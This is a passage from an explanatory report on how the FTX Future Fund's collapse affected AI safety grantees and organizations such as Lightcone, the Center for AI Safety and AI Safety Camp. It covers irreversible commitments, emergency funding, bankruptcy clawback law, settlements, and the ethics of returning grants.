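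The newer complaints still rest largely on impressions. Rowe recalled that in the FTX era almost any project that used the right vocabulary could get funded, which is hard to reconcile with the open call's 96% rejection rate. When a commenter pointed to large funding gaps at the time, he agreed that he had overgeneralized. James Özden, who has worked at a foundation, said he was seeing more groups "cosplaying" an interest in effective altruism to get money, but gave no examples. *Maybe this will sound impolite* (2026) revived CitizenTen's warning after a widely shared article predicted $37 billion to $100 billion in new giving, and compared such publicity to a billboard for scammers.

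*Incoming money integrity and collective action problems* (2026) offers somewhat better testimony, from someone who has worked with major donors for some time. According to the post, people fairly often present a project as whatever the donor cares about, such as describing work to reduce the suffering of chickens as climate work. A donor who discovers this will check the next applicant more carefully, so other groups lose time and money because of one group's dishonesty. The post recommends that busy donors give through specialist funds. A commenter replied that this would mean less grift but also fewer experiments, and praised the Future Fund's regranting program for letting more people take risks. Another commenter, who had almost received a grant from that program, wanted more experiments like it but guessed that they also waste a lot of money.

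In *Preparing for a Flush Future*, Sam Anschell (2026) suggested that as funding grows, organizations should spend more on compliance, conflict-of-interest policies, and checking new hires for past misconduct. These measures would use some of the new money and some of the time of experienced staff, who were already scarce in 2022.

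## Hires, leases and career changes that were hard to undo

An irreversible commitment is a step that is harder to undo than to take. A research group can sign a lease in an afternoon and owe rent for two years, and a student who leaves a degree with one email may never get the place back. Grantees make these commitments after a funder promises them money, and they bear most of the loss if the money never arrives.

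Whether a step like this makes sense depends on how likely the money is to stop. Let p be the chance that it stops, b the benefit if it continues, and c the loss if it stops. The step is worth taking when

p < b / (b + c)

In a hypothetical case, someone who would gain the equivalent of $60,000 from a new research job, and lose $20,000 if the grant fell through, should take the job if the risk of that happening is below 75%. If taking the job means giving up a position worth $180,000 that nobody will offer again, the limit drops to 25%. The same bankruptcy could therefore harm some grantees far more than others.

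Fast growth makes a sudden loss of funding more harmful, even if every hire was a good one, because a larger share of the hires, leases and career changes are recent when the money stops. Recent hires have had little time to do the work that would justify their training. If a field's staff grows by a fraction g in a year and nobody leaves, people hired within that year make up g / (1 + g) of the total, which is 17% if the staff grows by a fifth and 50% if it doubles.

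Some steps are much harder to reverse than others. From easiest to hardest, they run roughly as follows:

| Step | What undoing it involves | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Offering a prize | Announcing that the contest is over | Entrants who have already done the work |
| Paying a stipend for a year or less | Nothing, because it ends by itself | A recipient who gave something up for it |
| Renting a serviced office | A month or two of notice | The tenants |
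| Hiring salaried staff | Notice, severance and the loss of their training | Employer and employee |
| Buying and converting a building | Finding a buyer who wants the alterations | The owner and its lender |
| Leaving a job or degree | Persuading someone to take the person back | The person who left |

A short stipend can belong at the bottom of the table if the recipient gave something up to accept it. Braden Leach, for example, was a law student who risked a career in commercial law when he chose a modest biosecurity grant over a pending law firm offer.

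### Lightcone's offices

Lightcone Infrastructure is the best-documented case of an AI safety group that expanded while FTX money was available. It opened shared offices in downtown Berkeley in August 2021, six months before the Future Fund launched, and FTX later helped keep them going. Each month, Lightcone paid about $70,000 in rent, $35,000 for food and drink, and $5,000 for contractors. Between 500 and 600 people, including guests, used the offices at some point, and FAR AI, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there.

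Lightcone started in a WeWork, a serviced office, because it wanted to find out quickly whether anyone would come, and it had the office running within three weeks. It stayed for about a year while it looked for a permanent home, because it wanted to be able to leave within two months. The rent was about 1.5 times that of an ordinary lease, which would have cost roughly $47,000 a month but run for one to two years. Lightcone was therefore paying about $23,000 extra a month to avoid an irreversible commitment of up to $1.1 million.

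It used this flexibility in late January 2023, when Ben Pace, who ran the offices with Oliver Habryka, announced that the offices would close on 24 March. He had interviewed the leaders of the three organizations and 13 other people who worked there, and he thought eight weeks was long enough for everyone to make new plans.

The offices closed more because of doubts about the community around them than because of a shortage of money. Habryka wrote that he had justified the offices on the assumption that this community was roughly on track to solve important problems. He had doubted this since before FTX fell, and the collapse greatly strengthened his doubts. He had come to think it quite possible that helping the community grow did harm. Pace did not think the cost had much to do with the decision, and expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept paying. FTX's collapse therefore contributed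 to the closure, but the offices would probably have closed even if another donor had replaced all the lost funding.

Pace also found an office hard to experiment with, because running one mostly meant promising people a basic resource and then staying out of their way. This problem applies to other long-lived projects too. He would have preferred a series of workshops and retreats, followed by larger investments in the few people who did best.

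One commenter on the closure thought the offices had been poor value. The commenter put their cost at $185,000 a month and assumed that about 30 people worked there full-time, each of whom would have been a third less productive elsewhere. On those assumptions, the offices added ten person-months of work each month. The commenter claimed that the same money could have supported 50 people in Europe who would not otherwise have worked on AI risk.

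The $185,000 appears to be a mistake, because it counts Lightcone's staff time as $75,000 a month when it was $75,000 a year. The correct figure is about $116,000, which at the commenter's rate would support 31 people, still about three times as many as ten. Pace replied that it is easy to find 50 people to accept free money, but not to get them to do hard, specific work. He also said he hadn't felt that the offices were competing with other projects for money, since two funders with billions of dollars couldn't find enough to spend it on. If many people running projects thought this way, they had little reason to look for cheaper ways to do the same work.

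### The hotel

Lightcone's other large project was much harder to reverse. Lightcone used a loan from Jaan Tallinn to buy the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down hotel in Berkeley, for $16.5 million and turned it into a conference venue called Lighthaven. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a fundraising appeal from late 2024, Habryka wrote that FTX never funded Lighthaven directly but encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Because of that encouragement, he never intended the venue to break even.

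Lightcone spent about $10.5 million in the year to mid-2023, which Habryka described as heavily supported by FTX. Of this, $6.25 million went to the renovation, $2.25 million to the offices and to houses where visitors could stay for up to three weeks, $1.2 million to LessWrong, and $800,000 to administration and smaller projects. Excluding the building work, Lightcone spent an average of about $2.3 million a year between 2020 and early 2023.

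For the following year it planned to spend $3 million after rental income. Most of the drop came from finishing the renovation and closing the offices, and the plan still included $1.6 million for nine core staff. Habryka later described the change as a fall from $8 million a year to $3 million, probably because about $3.2 million of the renovation money had added to the property's value.

The plan also included $1 million of interest on the loan, which Lightcone Infrastructure owed regardless of donations. By June 2023, Lightcone was asking donors for $3 million to $6 million and described funding as quite tight since the collapse. A group that had spent its money on events or stipends during the boom could simply have cut back on them.

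Selling the building quickly would also have cost Lightcone money, probably about $5 million. Habryka later valued it at about $20 million, the size of the mortgage after Lightcone had borrowed more for building work. But he thought most buyers would pay something like $15 million, because they would turn it back into an ordinary hotel and throw away most of the alterations.

Lightcone kept the building and earned about $1.8 million in revenue from it in 2024, compared with a projected $1 million, but upkeep cost twice as much as planned. Lighthaven lost $800,000 that year after interest, and Habryka expected it to break even in 2025. He estimated that the project had cost about $2.5 million more than keeping the rented offices would have.

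Habryka guesses that Lighthaven was worth buying even without FTX, but that nobody would have taken the risk without FTX in the background. Both claims are plausible, since a boom can pay for good projects that cautious funders would turn down, and a building remains useful after the donor who encouraged it has gone. But one success doesn't show that the gamble was sensible. Renovation costs came out near the top of the range Habryka had expected, and if demand had been equally disappointing, Lightcone would have owed $1 million a year on a venue it couldn't fill.

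### Was there a hiring spree?

The few staff numbers on record for AI safety groups are small, even though spending grew quickly. Lightcone had nine core staff after its most expensive year. Habryka told a prospective donor in 2023 that if his budget doubled he would hire only slightly faster, because he thought organizations very often fail by hiring too fast.

The Center for AI Safety could have grown quickly in 2022, when FTX and Open Philanthropy both gave it large grants. Its tax filing for that year, its first, lists five employees. The center was founded in April, and by the end of the year it had taken in $6.66 million and spent about $817,000, an eighth of its income. It ended the year with $5.9 million in assets, enough to keep spending at the same monthly rate for more than five years.

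FTX reportedly gave the center $6.5 million and Open Philanthropy awarded it $5.16 million, together far more than the center's income for the year, so the filing can't include all of both grants. One of them may have arrived later or gone through another organization. Either way, the center was saving much more than it spent.

The center also spent its money on temporary projects: a workshop that drew more than 140 papers, a contest to detect hidden malicious behavior in AI models, and a fellowship for philosophers. The summer course that Woodside managed had ended before FTX failed, so the bankruptcy didn't interrupt anyone's studies. According to Oliver Z, the center at some point advertised for two managers, an engineer and a chief of staff. Those four hires would have nearly doubled its staff of five, but four hires are too few to do much damage to a field.

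These figures don't rule out a hiring spree elsewhere, since a group that hired too many people and then closed would have left fewer records than Lightcone or the center. Still, because so many of the Future Fund's AI grants were small ones to individuals, the people most vulnerable to a sudden loss of funding were often living on a single grant, without an employer who could move them to another project or keep paying them for a few months.

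### What happened to groups when the money stopped

An anonymous source quoted by Financial Advisor said the bankruptcy left roughly $90 million in promised grants unpaid. Some organizations could cover the gap. The news organization ProPublica, still waiting for two installments of its grant, told its staff that it would use other resources to continue the work, according to Fortune. ProPublica does not work on AI safety, but its case shows how much easier it is for a large organization with many donors to keep a promise to its employees.

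The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety nonprofit, was also in a comfortable position. It wrote in *Funding from FTX* that it had spent little of its grant and that other supporters were happy to cover the shortfall. ARC acknowledged that deciding what to do about the grant was harder for groups that had spent their money on projects they would not have started without FTX.

AI Safety Camp fared much worse. It organizes part-time research teams, mostly online, so that people can find out whether AI safety suits them before they leave a job or degree. Some of its earlier grants had come from FTX money, and after the collapse it froze $255,000 in case FTX's creditors demanded it back. In June 2023 it froze a year of salary for its three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and the two remaining organizers ran the next camp as volunteers. They had $99,000 from the Survival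 and Flourishing Fund, but only for participants' stipends.

AI Safety Camp's attempts to raise money show how little was available to a small group. A private donor gave €5,000. Five others offered $7,000 through Manifund if the camp could raise another $21,000. The total of $28,000 would be about a ninth of what the camp had frozen. The camp said it might pay for a minimal program in which the organizers helped teams to start, then left them alone after two and a half months. The organizers no longer had the savings to run another round unpaid. The camp survived, though, and later asked for money to run an eleventh edition.

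AI Safety Camp suffered even though it had only three employees and an inexpensive program, because it depended on a few donors and couldn't safely spend money it already held. Lightcone had expanded far more, but it kept its building and most of its work. If growing too fast had been the main cause of the damage, Lightcone should have suffered more. However, two organizations are a very small sample, and Lightcone had a wealthy lender and better-known leaders.

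FAR AI, a research group with its main office at Lightcone's, did better still. It lost that office in March 2023, and the Future Fund had provided the prize money for one of its contests. But *FAR.AI — Inverse Scaling Prize*, a page on Longterm Wiki, lists two general support grants to the group dated January 2023, worth $3.1 million together, and another $464,000 that July. In 2025 alone it received commitments of more than $30 million, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A group that loses one donor needn't shrink for long if other funders want the same work.

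### Prizes

A prize should be the easiest kind of spending to reverse, because the funder doesn't have to pay anyone until the contest ends. The Future Fund's largest prize, the AI Worldview Prize, opened on 23 September 2022 and was meant to run for three months. It offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that changed the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI, or that a panel of expert forecasters found informative. The fund's staff resigned six weeks before the contest was due to close.

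One entrant wrote on the EA Forum that they had already spent a couple of weeks on research and planned to spend five more, and asked whether another funder might take over the contest. Another, who had spent considerable time on an essay, suggested replacing the prizes with a top award of $250,000, two smaller ones, and ten honorable mentions of $50,000 each, for a total of $1 million. This entrant thought the original top prize had always been unlikely to be paid, because it required a very large change in experts' estimates.

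Open Philanthropy took over the Future Fund's AI worldviews contest ten days after the bankruptcy. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised that work posted after 23 September would be eligible, so that publishing early would not disqualify anyone. Open Philanthropy (2023) offered a total of $225,000 for six winning entries, less than a sixth of the Future Fund's top prize. It hoped the smaller prizes would encourage people who had started work for the earlier contest to share it.

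Schukraft (2023) reported that the new contest drew 135 submissions when he named the winners that September. First prizes were $50,000. Nobody knows how many people had abandoned entries for the Future Fund or how many of the 135 submissions came from them, but the field seems to have recovered much of the effort for a small fraction of the advertised money. That suggests the Future Fund had offered far more than it needed to attract entries, although the largest prizes might have drawn people who would not enter for $50,000.

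FAR AI's Inverse Scaling Prize rewarded people who found tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. Open Philanthropy gave FAR AI $49,500 for it in December 2022. The grant probably replaced money from FTX, since the Future Fund had been paying for the prizes and the bankruptcy had come a month earlier, though Open Philanthropy did not say so.

### Students and researchers

The most detailed case of an individual who lost funding comes from outside AI safety. Korbinian Kettnaker began a four-year doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at the University of Cambridge in October 2022, according to the Reuters report *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023). The Future Fund had approved a $158,000 grant to cover his tuition of about £27,000 a year and a yearly stipend of £18,000. The money had not arrived by November,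 but he expected it in time for his first bill.

When he read that FTX was failing, he did not realize at first that it affected him. His college gave him until 31 January to find other funding. He couldn't, so he asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February. At the exchange rate Reuters used, his fees and stipend came to about $56,000 a year, so even if FTX had paid in full, the grant would have covered a little under three of his four years. Many doctoral students start with part of their degree unfunded.

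Kettnaker's case shows how a grantee can bear the loss when a funder delays payment. The Future Fund could approve a grant within days, but a student has to accept a place months ahead and start on a fixed date. Anyone who waited for the money would have missed the year. A funder could have moved fast without exposing people to this risk by paying for the first year before the course started.

Other researchers were in a similar position, though mostly outside AI safety. Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with grants of more than $100,000 each, and more than $13 million in total for university-linked projects, based on the fund's announcements. These universities included Cornell, where Lionel Levine had his grant for alignment theory. Williams's *FTX Collapse Imperils Philanthropic Research Funding* and the journal *Science* both reported that November on scientists,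 most of them in natural science, whose promised money was in doubt. None of these reports gives the number of projects that stopped.

Estimates of how many people the collapse harmed are mostly guesses. An anonymous American grantee told Howcroft that hundreds of university students had probably received between $10,000 and $50,000, judging by the numbers in online groups. This is probably too high for direct grants from the Future Fund. By June it had made only 119 grants of less than $50,000, and some of those were under $10,000 or went to non-students. Including later grants and money that students received through other organizations could raise the number.

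Receiving a grant doesn't mean that someone changed careers and regretted it. A student whose summer stipend had already been paid may have lost nothing, while someone who had left a job for a grant that was never paid could have lost a year's income. One commenter guessed that hundreds of people made career moves they regretted, but nobody seems to have surveyed the grantees. The clearest documented job loss in AI safety is that of AI Safety Camp's operations coordinator.

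Some career changes may also have been worth making despite the collapse. A person who left a software job for AI safety in the summer of 2022 and found another funder by spring would have had an unpleasant winter but stayed in the field. Others would have returned to better-paid work with a few months of research experience. It is impossible to say which was more common without a survey, and newspapers are more likely to report stories like Kettnaker's than uneventful returns to an old employer.

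### Emergency money

Help for stranded grantees came quickly but in small amounts. On 13 November, two days after the bankruptcy, Nonlinear, an organization that supported AI safety projects, offered bridge money to Future Fund grantees who needed less than $10,000 (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022, *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding*). The application form took less than ten minutes. Nonlinear used money from its founders and from people earning to give, and avoided any that had come from FTX. It described its budget as small and does not seem to have published a total.

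Less than $10,000 could pay someone's rent for a month or two while they looked for work, but it would have covered only about two months of Kettnaker's costs. Other offers were smaller, such as a scheme for AI safety projects that had $6,000 in total for grants of up to $2,000.

Open Philanthropy could offer far more, and it invited applications from Future Fund grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community. It kept the form short and asked applicants to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund instead of writing anything new. It prioritized urgent applications that looked clearly strong, and less certain ones could take six weeks or more. Grantees with savings could apply too, even if the lost funding would not affect them for several months.

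Open Philanthropy judged the applications by the same standard as its other longtermist grants, at a time when it was raising its funding bar, and warned that it might reject a sizable fraction of them. But it promised to take into account the benefits of stability, which matters for work already under way. A project that has spent half its budget may need only the other half to produce all its results, so finishing it can be a better use of money than starting an equally good new one.

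Open Philanthropy's program for Future Fund grantees affected by the collapse included a total of $753,162 to support career transitions. At a hypothetical average of $30,000 per grant, that would have supported about 25 people. The total was less than 1% of the roughly $90 million in unpaid promises, but it excludes grants to organizations, which Open Philanthropy recorded separately, so the whole rescue was larger. Five months after the call for applications opened, someone asked on the forum how many grants it had produced and how much they were worth, but apparently got no answer.

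Open Philanthropy declined to insure grantees against having to return money they had already received. One objection was that insurance could encourage FTX's creditors to sue, since they would have little to gain from suing a student with no savings unless a rich backer covered the repayment. Open Philanthropy did accept applications from people who had been paid and wanted to set the money aside for the creditors. New funding would let them keep working while they waited to find out whether they could keep the original grant.

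## Clawback: when money already received may have to be returned

When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can sometimes demand the return of money it paid out months or years earlier, which is called a clawback. The money goes to the bankruptcy estate, the pool of assets used to repay creditors, who in FTX's case were mostly its customers. Future Fund grantees therefore might have to return money already in their accounts. A group's runway, or how long it could operate on the money it held, could be much shorter than its bank balance suggested.

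### Preferences and fraudulent transfers

American bankruptcy law allows two main kinds of clawback claim. One is a preference claim, which stops a failing company from favoring some creditors over others. Suppose a company owes money to ten suppliers and pays one in full the week before it collapses. The other nine then have less to share. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Avoidance Powers*, a chapter of a manual on civil cases, the estate can undo a payment the company made to a creditor for an existing debt while insolvent (owing more than it owned). The payment must fall within the 90 days before the bankruptcy, or within a year if the creditor was an insider, and must have given the creditor more than a liquidation would have. Courts presume that the company was insolvent during those 90 days, and it is no defense that the creditor didn't know the company was in trouble.

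Most grants don't fit this description well, because a gift doesn't repay a debt. But Molly Kovite, Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, warned in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that the estate would probably ask for money back from anyone FTX had paid since about 11 August. One commenter had heard from lawyers that preference claims were very unlikely to apply to Future Fund grantees. Another pointed out that both could be right, because a demand letter costs almost nothing to send, even if the claim would probably fail in court.

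Fraudulent transfer claims were a much greater danger to grantees. A recipient can face one without having done anything dishonest. *Title 11* of the U.S. Code lets the estate undo a payment made in the two years before the bankruptcy if the company intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. The estate can also undo a payment without proving intent if the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was insolvent or dangerously short of capital at the time. For FTX, that two-year period began in November 2020, so it covered every payment the Future Fund made.

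State laws often reach further back. *Fraudulent Transfers*, a textbook chapter, explains that bankruptcy law lets estates use state law, and that in many cases they rely on it. Florida's period, for example, is four years, according to the law firm Barnes Walker's *Section 548*.

A charity has a weak defense because it usually gave the donor nothing in exchange. Someone who received money in good faith can keep it to the extent that they gave value for it, but the U.S. Code defines value as property or the settling of a debt. A caterer who sold lunches to FTX gave value, but a group that spent a grant on alignment research produced nothing FTX's creditors could share, even if the research benefited the world. One commenter on Kovite's post suggested that grants might have been worth something to FTX because they improved its reputation. That argument could help a little, though another commenter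 doubted that courts would accept charitable work as value.

The law protects some gifts to charity, but only those from individuals, and FTX's money came from companies. A charity can keep an individual's gift if the donor didn't intend to defraud anyone and the gift was either at most 15% of the donor's gross annual income or in line with the donor's usual giving.

People paid by a grantee were in a stronger position than the grantee. A commenter on one of Kovite's posts explained that the estate can pursue money through a series of recipients, so a grant was not safe just because it had passed through the FTX Foundation, which was not bankrupt. But a later recipient can keep the money if they gave something for it in good faith and without knowing that the original payment could be challenged. A researcher who earned a salary from a grantee gave work in return, while a charity that received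 part of the grant as a gift would find it harder to argue that it had given anything for the money.

Grantees still waiting for money could file a claim as creditors in the same bankruptcy if they had a binding agreement with FTX. Someone halfway through a grant might therefore owe the estate the first installment while claiming the second.

### A $1 million grant with $800,000 spent

Suppose an AI safety group received $1 million from FTX in June 2022 and has spent $800,000 of it on salaries and rent when the estate demands the money back. The estate can claim the whole $1 million, because the claim is based on what FTX paid, not on what the group has left. The staff and the landlord keep what they earned. How much the group could lose depends on what it owns besides the remaining $200,000.

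| Other savings | Most the estate could collect | What the group would have left |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | Nothing |
| $300,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| $1 million | $1 million | $200,000 |

Savings are a group's best protection when a funder stops paying, but they also give the FTX estate more to collect. If another donor gives the group $300,000 during the dispute, that money may also end up with FTX's creditors. Other donors therefore have a reason to wait until the claim is over, and the group could run out of money without losing in court.

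Fighting the claim is expensive. Say the group with $1 million in savings has a 20% chance of winning and would spend $100,000 on lawyers. Its expected cost is

0.8 × $1,000,000 + $100,000 = $900,000

so it should accept any settlement below $900,000. A group with no savings would have to pay its lawyers out of the $200,000 that the estate hopes to collect. If they cost $100,000, the estate could recover at most $100,000, so both sides would do better to settle early for something in between.

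### How the threat of claims affected grantees

Grantees began to act on this risk within days of the bankruptcy, long before most of them heard from FTX's lawyers. AI Safety Camp's frozen $255,000 was one result. ARC set aside its whole $1.25 million grant and returned it in 2024, so the money supported no research in the meantime. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Center* records a general support grant to ARC of $1.25 million in November 2022. The record doesn't connect the two grants, but if Open Philanthropy was replacing the FTX money, it used its own AI budget to protect ARC from the risk of clawback.

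Returning the money immediately was also risky. FTX's new managers announced a process for voluntary returns in December 2022, and *Process for returning FTX funds announced* warned grantees to obtain a written release from further claims first. Without one, a grantee who returned the money might later be told to pay it again. Kovite strongly recommended hiring a bankruptcy lawyer before starting, which could cost a student or a small group a large part of what they had left.

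Even a cooperative settlement had significant costs. GiveWell, the charity evaluator, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through another organization, the New Venture Fund, and passed it on to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell returned $625,000 of its $750,000 share, so the deduction for costs was $125,000, or a sixth of the share.

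Habryka says Lightcone didn't answer the FTX estate's letters because of legal advice. He spent several months in 2023 interviewing bankruptcy lawyers and asked each of them how to respond. He recalls that practically all of them told him to wait, because nobody yet knew whether the estate was in a position to settle and it could use anything he told it against him. The estate's complaint against Lightcone later mentioned the unanswered letters. Habryka now thinks that not responding was something of a mistake.

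The risk of a claim also discouraged people from discussing their grants in public. Kovite urged readers of her forum posts to assume that FTX's lawyers would see their comments. Habryka declined to answer some questions about his settlement offer in case he lost the right to keep his lawyers' advice confidential. Grantees had a strong reason not to say how they had spent the money or whether it had done any good, which probably helps explain why so few of them have published results.

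Kovite wrote in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* that the deadline for suing grantees had passed in November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy. A grantee could therefore have been unsure of keeping the money for two years, more than twice as long as the Future Fund existed.

### What the estate recovered

The bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner, whose May 2024 report gives the best overall figures. Sullivan & Cromwell, the estate's main law firm, had listed over 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. It pursued the largest first and worked down. Without suing anyone, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits. For the smallest donations, the lawyers concluded that recovery would probably cost more than it brought in. At $2,000 an hour, a plausible rate for a senior bankruptcy lawyer, recovering a $50,000 grant in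 full would pay for only 25 hours of work.

The 1,200 donations included gifts from other parts of FTX, many of which had nothing to do with AI safety. So the estate didn't necessarily recover nearly all of the Future Fund's grants, even though the $70 million is about as much as the fund seems to have paid out in total. The estate eventually decided the smallest gifts weren't worth pursuing, but many people with grants under $50,000 had already received letters demanding repayment.

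These are the main cases on record involving AI safety groups or the organizations around them, with three outside the field for comparison.

| Recipient | FTX money at issue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $26.8M from 2022 | Repaid in full under settlements |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5M | Estate sought a subpoena in October 2023 |
| Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone | About $5M | Estate sued in May 2024 |
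| ARC | $1.25M | Returned by 2024, less costs |
| BERI | All its FTX funds | Returned in a settlement |
| GiveWell | Half of $1.5M | Repaid $625,000 in May 2024 |
| Stanford University | About $5.5M | Said in September 2023 it would return the gifts |
| ProPublica | First part of a $5M grant | Agreed in November 2023 to return it |

Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism and several other projects, including the Long-Term Future Fund, made by far the largest repayment. Its American arm agreed to pay $22.5 million and its British arm paid $4.2 million, together $26,786,503, according to a discussion Habryka started on the forum. This was everything they had received from FTX in 2022, and more than a third of the $70 million if the examiner's total includes it. In return, the estate dropped its claims to about $2.7 million that FTX had given the American arm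 in 2018 and 2019. The American arm returned about 89% of what it had received, counting those older gifts.

One commenter thought Effective Ventures had most likely concluded that it had no workable defense for keeping the 2022 money. The older gifts were safer, partly because they fell outside most states' time limits for clawback and partly because it is less clear that Bankman-Fried's companies were insolvent that early.

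Effective Ventures announced that the funding for the settlements was already secured and that no new donations would go towards them. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was covering the cost. If he was right, the largest funder of AI safety was repaying FTX's customers with money it could otherwise have granted. The settlement did help people who had received FTX money through Effective Ventures' American arm, because the estate acknowledged, when it sought the court's approval, that suing many of them would be uneconomical. GiveWell's settlement similarly protected the charities it had funded.

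The Center for AI Safety, by contrast, refused to account voluntarily to the estate for the money it had received, which totaled $6.5 million between May and September 2022, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023). A phone call in August 2023 and emails in early October didn't resolve the matter, and the center didn't reply to a formal request on 10 October. Two weeks later the estate asked the court for a subpoena covering the payments and any related contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). A subpoena would require the center to provide information, not to repay the money, and there seems to be no public account of how the dispute ended.

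The sum was larger than the $5.9 million in assets the center held at the end of 2022, so a successful claim for the full amount could have taken all of them. This risk may be one reason the center kept so much of its money, though it has not said so.

On 13 May 2024, the estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills and was Lightcone's legal parent. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) also lists Lightcone and the company behind its hotel as defendants. The estate brought a fraudulent transfer claim, which supports the view that such claims were a greater danger to grantees than preference claims.

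Habryka said that about $4 million of the money had been grants, nearly all of which Lightcone had spent on its offices and websites by the time FTX collapsed. The other $1 million was a deposit FTX had provided for the hotel purchase. That sale closed on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and the company holding the deposit then couldn't reach anyone at FTX to return it. Lightcone later gave the company contact details, but the company apparently still had the money when the estate sued.

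Lightcone offered about $700,000, a large part of its cash and other assets, and the estate rejected this without a counteroffer. The offer amounted to 17.5 cents per dollar of grants, and one commenter asked why that would be fair to FTX's customers. Lightcone had limited ability to pay more. It had run out of money in early 2023 and was in debt until about the third quarter of that year. Habryka asked both of his main funders for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover what Lightcone already owed others. Lightcone stayed open despite the suit and still owned and ran its conference venue at the end of 2025.

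Habryka thinks the law treats charities badly, and he would like the protection for individuals' gifts to cover gifts from companies and foundations. A commenter replied that this wouldn't have helped Lightcone, because the protection doesn't apply when the donor intended to defraud its creditors. All of the transfers had also taken place within about seven months, and if the law protected gifts that recent, the owners of a failing company could give its remaining money to their favorite charities instead of repaying its creditors. The objection is a good one, and it means that a grantee's best protection is to learn more about the donor beforehand. The commenter suggested that protection for very large gifts might depend on whether the donor had a proper audit.

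### Claims since 2024

The November 2024 deadline ended the risk of clawback for most American grantees, unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to extend the deadline. Grantees abroad could be less certain. A commenter in New Zealand noted that the limit there is six years, but doubted that the estate would hire local lawyers over a small grant.

Since then, FTX has mostly been dropping lawsuits. Wittenberg's *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (2025) reports that FTX agreed in July 2025 to dismiss cases against six political organizations over roughly $28.75 million in donations. That month, the trust that took over the recoveries filed a new $50 million suit against the African payments company AZA Finance, but withdrew it in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust Ends $50 Million Suit Against African Fintech Firm* (2025). Bloomberg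 Law's *FTX Trust Drops $1.15 Billion Lawsuit Against Genesis Digital* (2026) reports that the trust dropped a much larger case, against a bitcoin mining company, in June 2026. None of these defendants was a charity, and there is no sign of a new claim against an AI safety group. The dismissals came too late to help groups that had settled in 2023 and 2024.

### Whether grantees ought to return the money

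Some grantees wanted to return money whether or not a court would make them. ARC said its grant belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors, although it reserved the right to change its mind if they got all their money back.

*The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, a forum post by someone outside effective altruism, argues that anyone who thinks it was wrong to take customers' money for good causes should also think it wrong to keep spending it on them. The post asks grantees to set aside any unspent money, however much good it might do, because people can't trade if one side may decide that the other's property would do more good elsewhere. It adds that a clear policy of returning unspent money would protect the community's reputation, since innocent beneficiaries of a theft have a harder time explaining themselves than innocent victims do. That January,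 a writer in CoinDesk (2023) similarly found it depressing that grantees were discussing how to set money aside rather than how to give it back.

The best-known defense of keeping the money came from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *IMPCO, don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money*, Yudkowsky (2022) compared a grantee who had done the promised work to the company that supplied FTX's electricity. He argued that nobody expects an electricity company or a plumber to return honest pay because the customer was a thief. He also doubted that Miami, which had sold FTX the naming rights to a sports arena for $135 million, would give all of that back. He thought critics demanded more of charity workers because people trying to be good are easier to make feel guilty. Grantees who could no longer do the work, he added, should perhaps return part of the money once it was clear that it would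 reach customers, but should keep enough to live on while they looked for a job.

Yudkowsky's comparison with the electricity company works well for a person who did a year's research for a modest salary, but it is less convincing for an organization with money left over. The electricity company kept the exchange running, which FTX's customers wanted, but those customers had no part in the deal between FTX and its grantees. Yudkowsky accepted one strong argument for repayment. FTX had claimed to be making money in order to do good, so returning the money would show the next person with the same idea that stealing doesn't help good causes. He thought a future billionaire could pay for this more easily than individual grantees could.

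Others argued that grantees should return only what the law required, because the money would do far more good with them than with the average FTX customer. This may be true of some grants, but the same reasoning could justify taking customers' money in the first place, which most effective altruists were then condemning.

Habryka agreed that grantees should try to get customers their money back but doubted that clawbacks were the best way to do it. In a comment on the post that favored assisting clawbacks, he worried that lawyers or large investors might take much of what grantees returned. He also thought FTX might have made some of its money honestly, in which case returning perhaps 20% of a grant could be fair. The post's author replied that nobody had entrusted grantees with these decisions and that grantees should leave them to the bankruptcy court.

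How much of a grant a group has left may be unclear. Habryka described an organization that had $3 million when it received $1 million from FTX and has since spent $2 million of the total. It still has the whole grant if it spent its own money first, but none of it if it spent FTX's money first. He guessed that the organization should count half of the grant as spent, which would leave $500,000 to return, but said a month-by month calculation could change the answer.

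The argument changed in early 2024, when FTX's lawyers told the court that they expected to repay customers and ordinary creditors in full. Cryptocurrency prices and the value of FTX's Anthropic stake had risen. *FTX expects to return all customer money*, a forum post about the news, quotes a bankruptcy lawyer who thought that clawback claims not based on fraud might in theory disappear. *Organizations that return FTX funds may be eligible to become creditors* goes further and argues that a charity could return its grant, become a creditor and get the money back, which would make returning it pointless. Its anonymous author was not a lawyer and relied partly on answers from a chatbot. A commenter replied that a charity that gave nothing in exchange for its grant would probably have no claim to file, which seems the better reading of the law.

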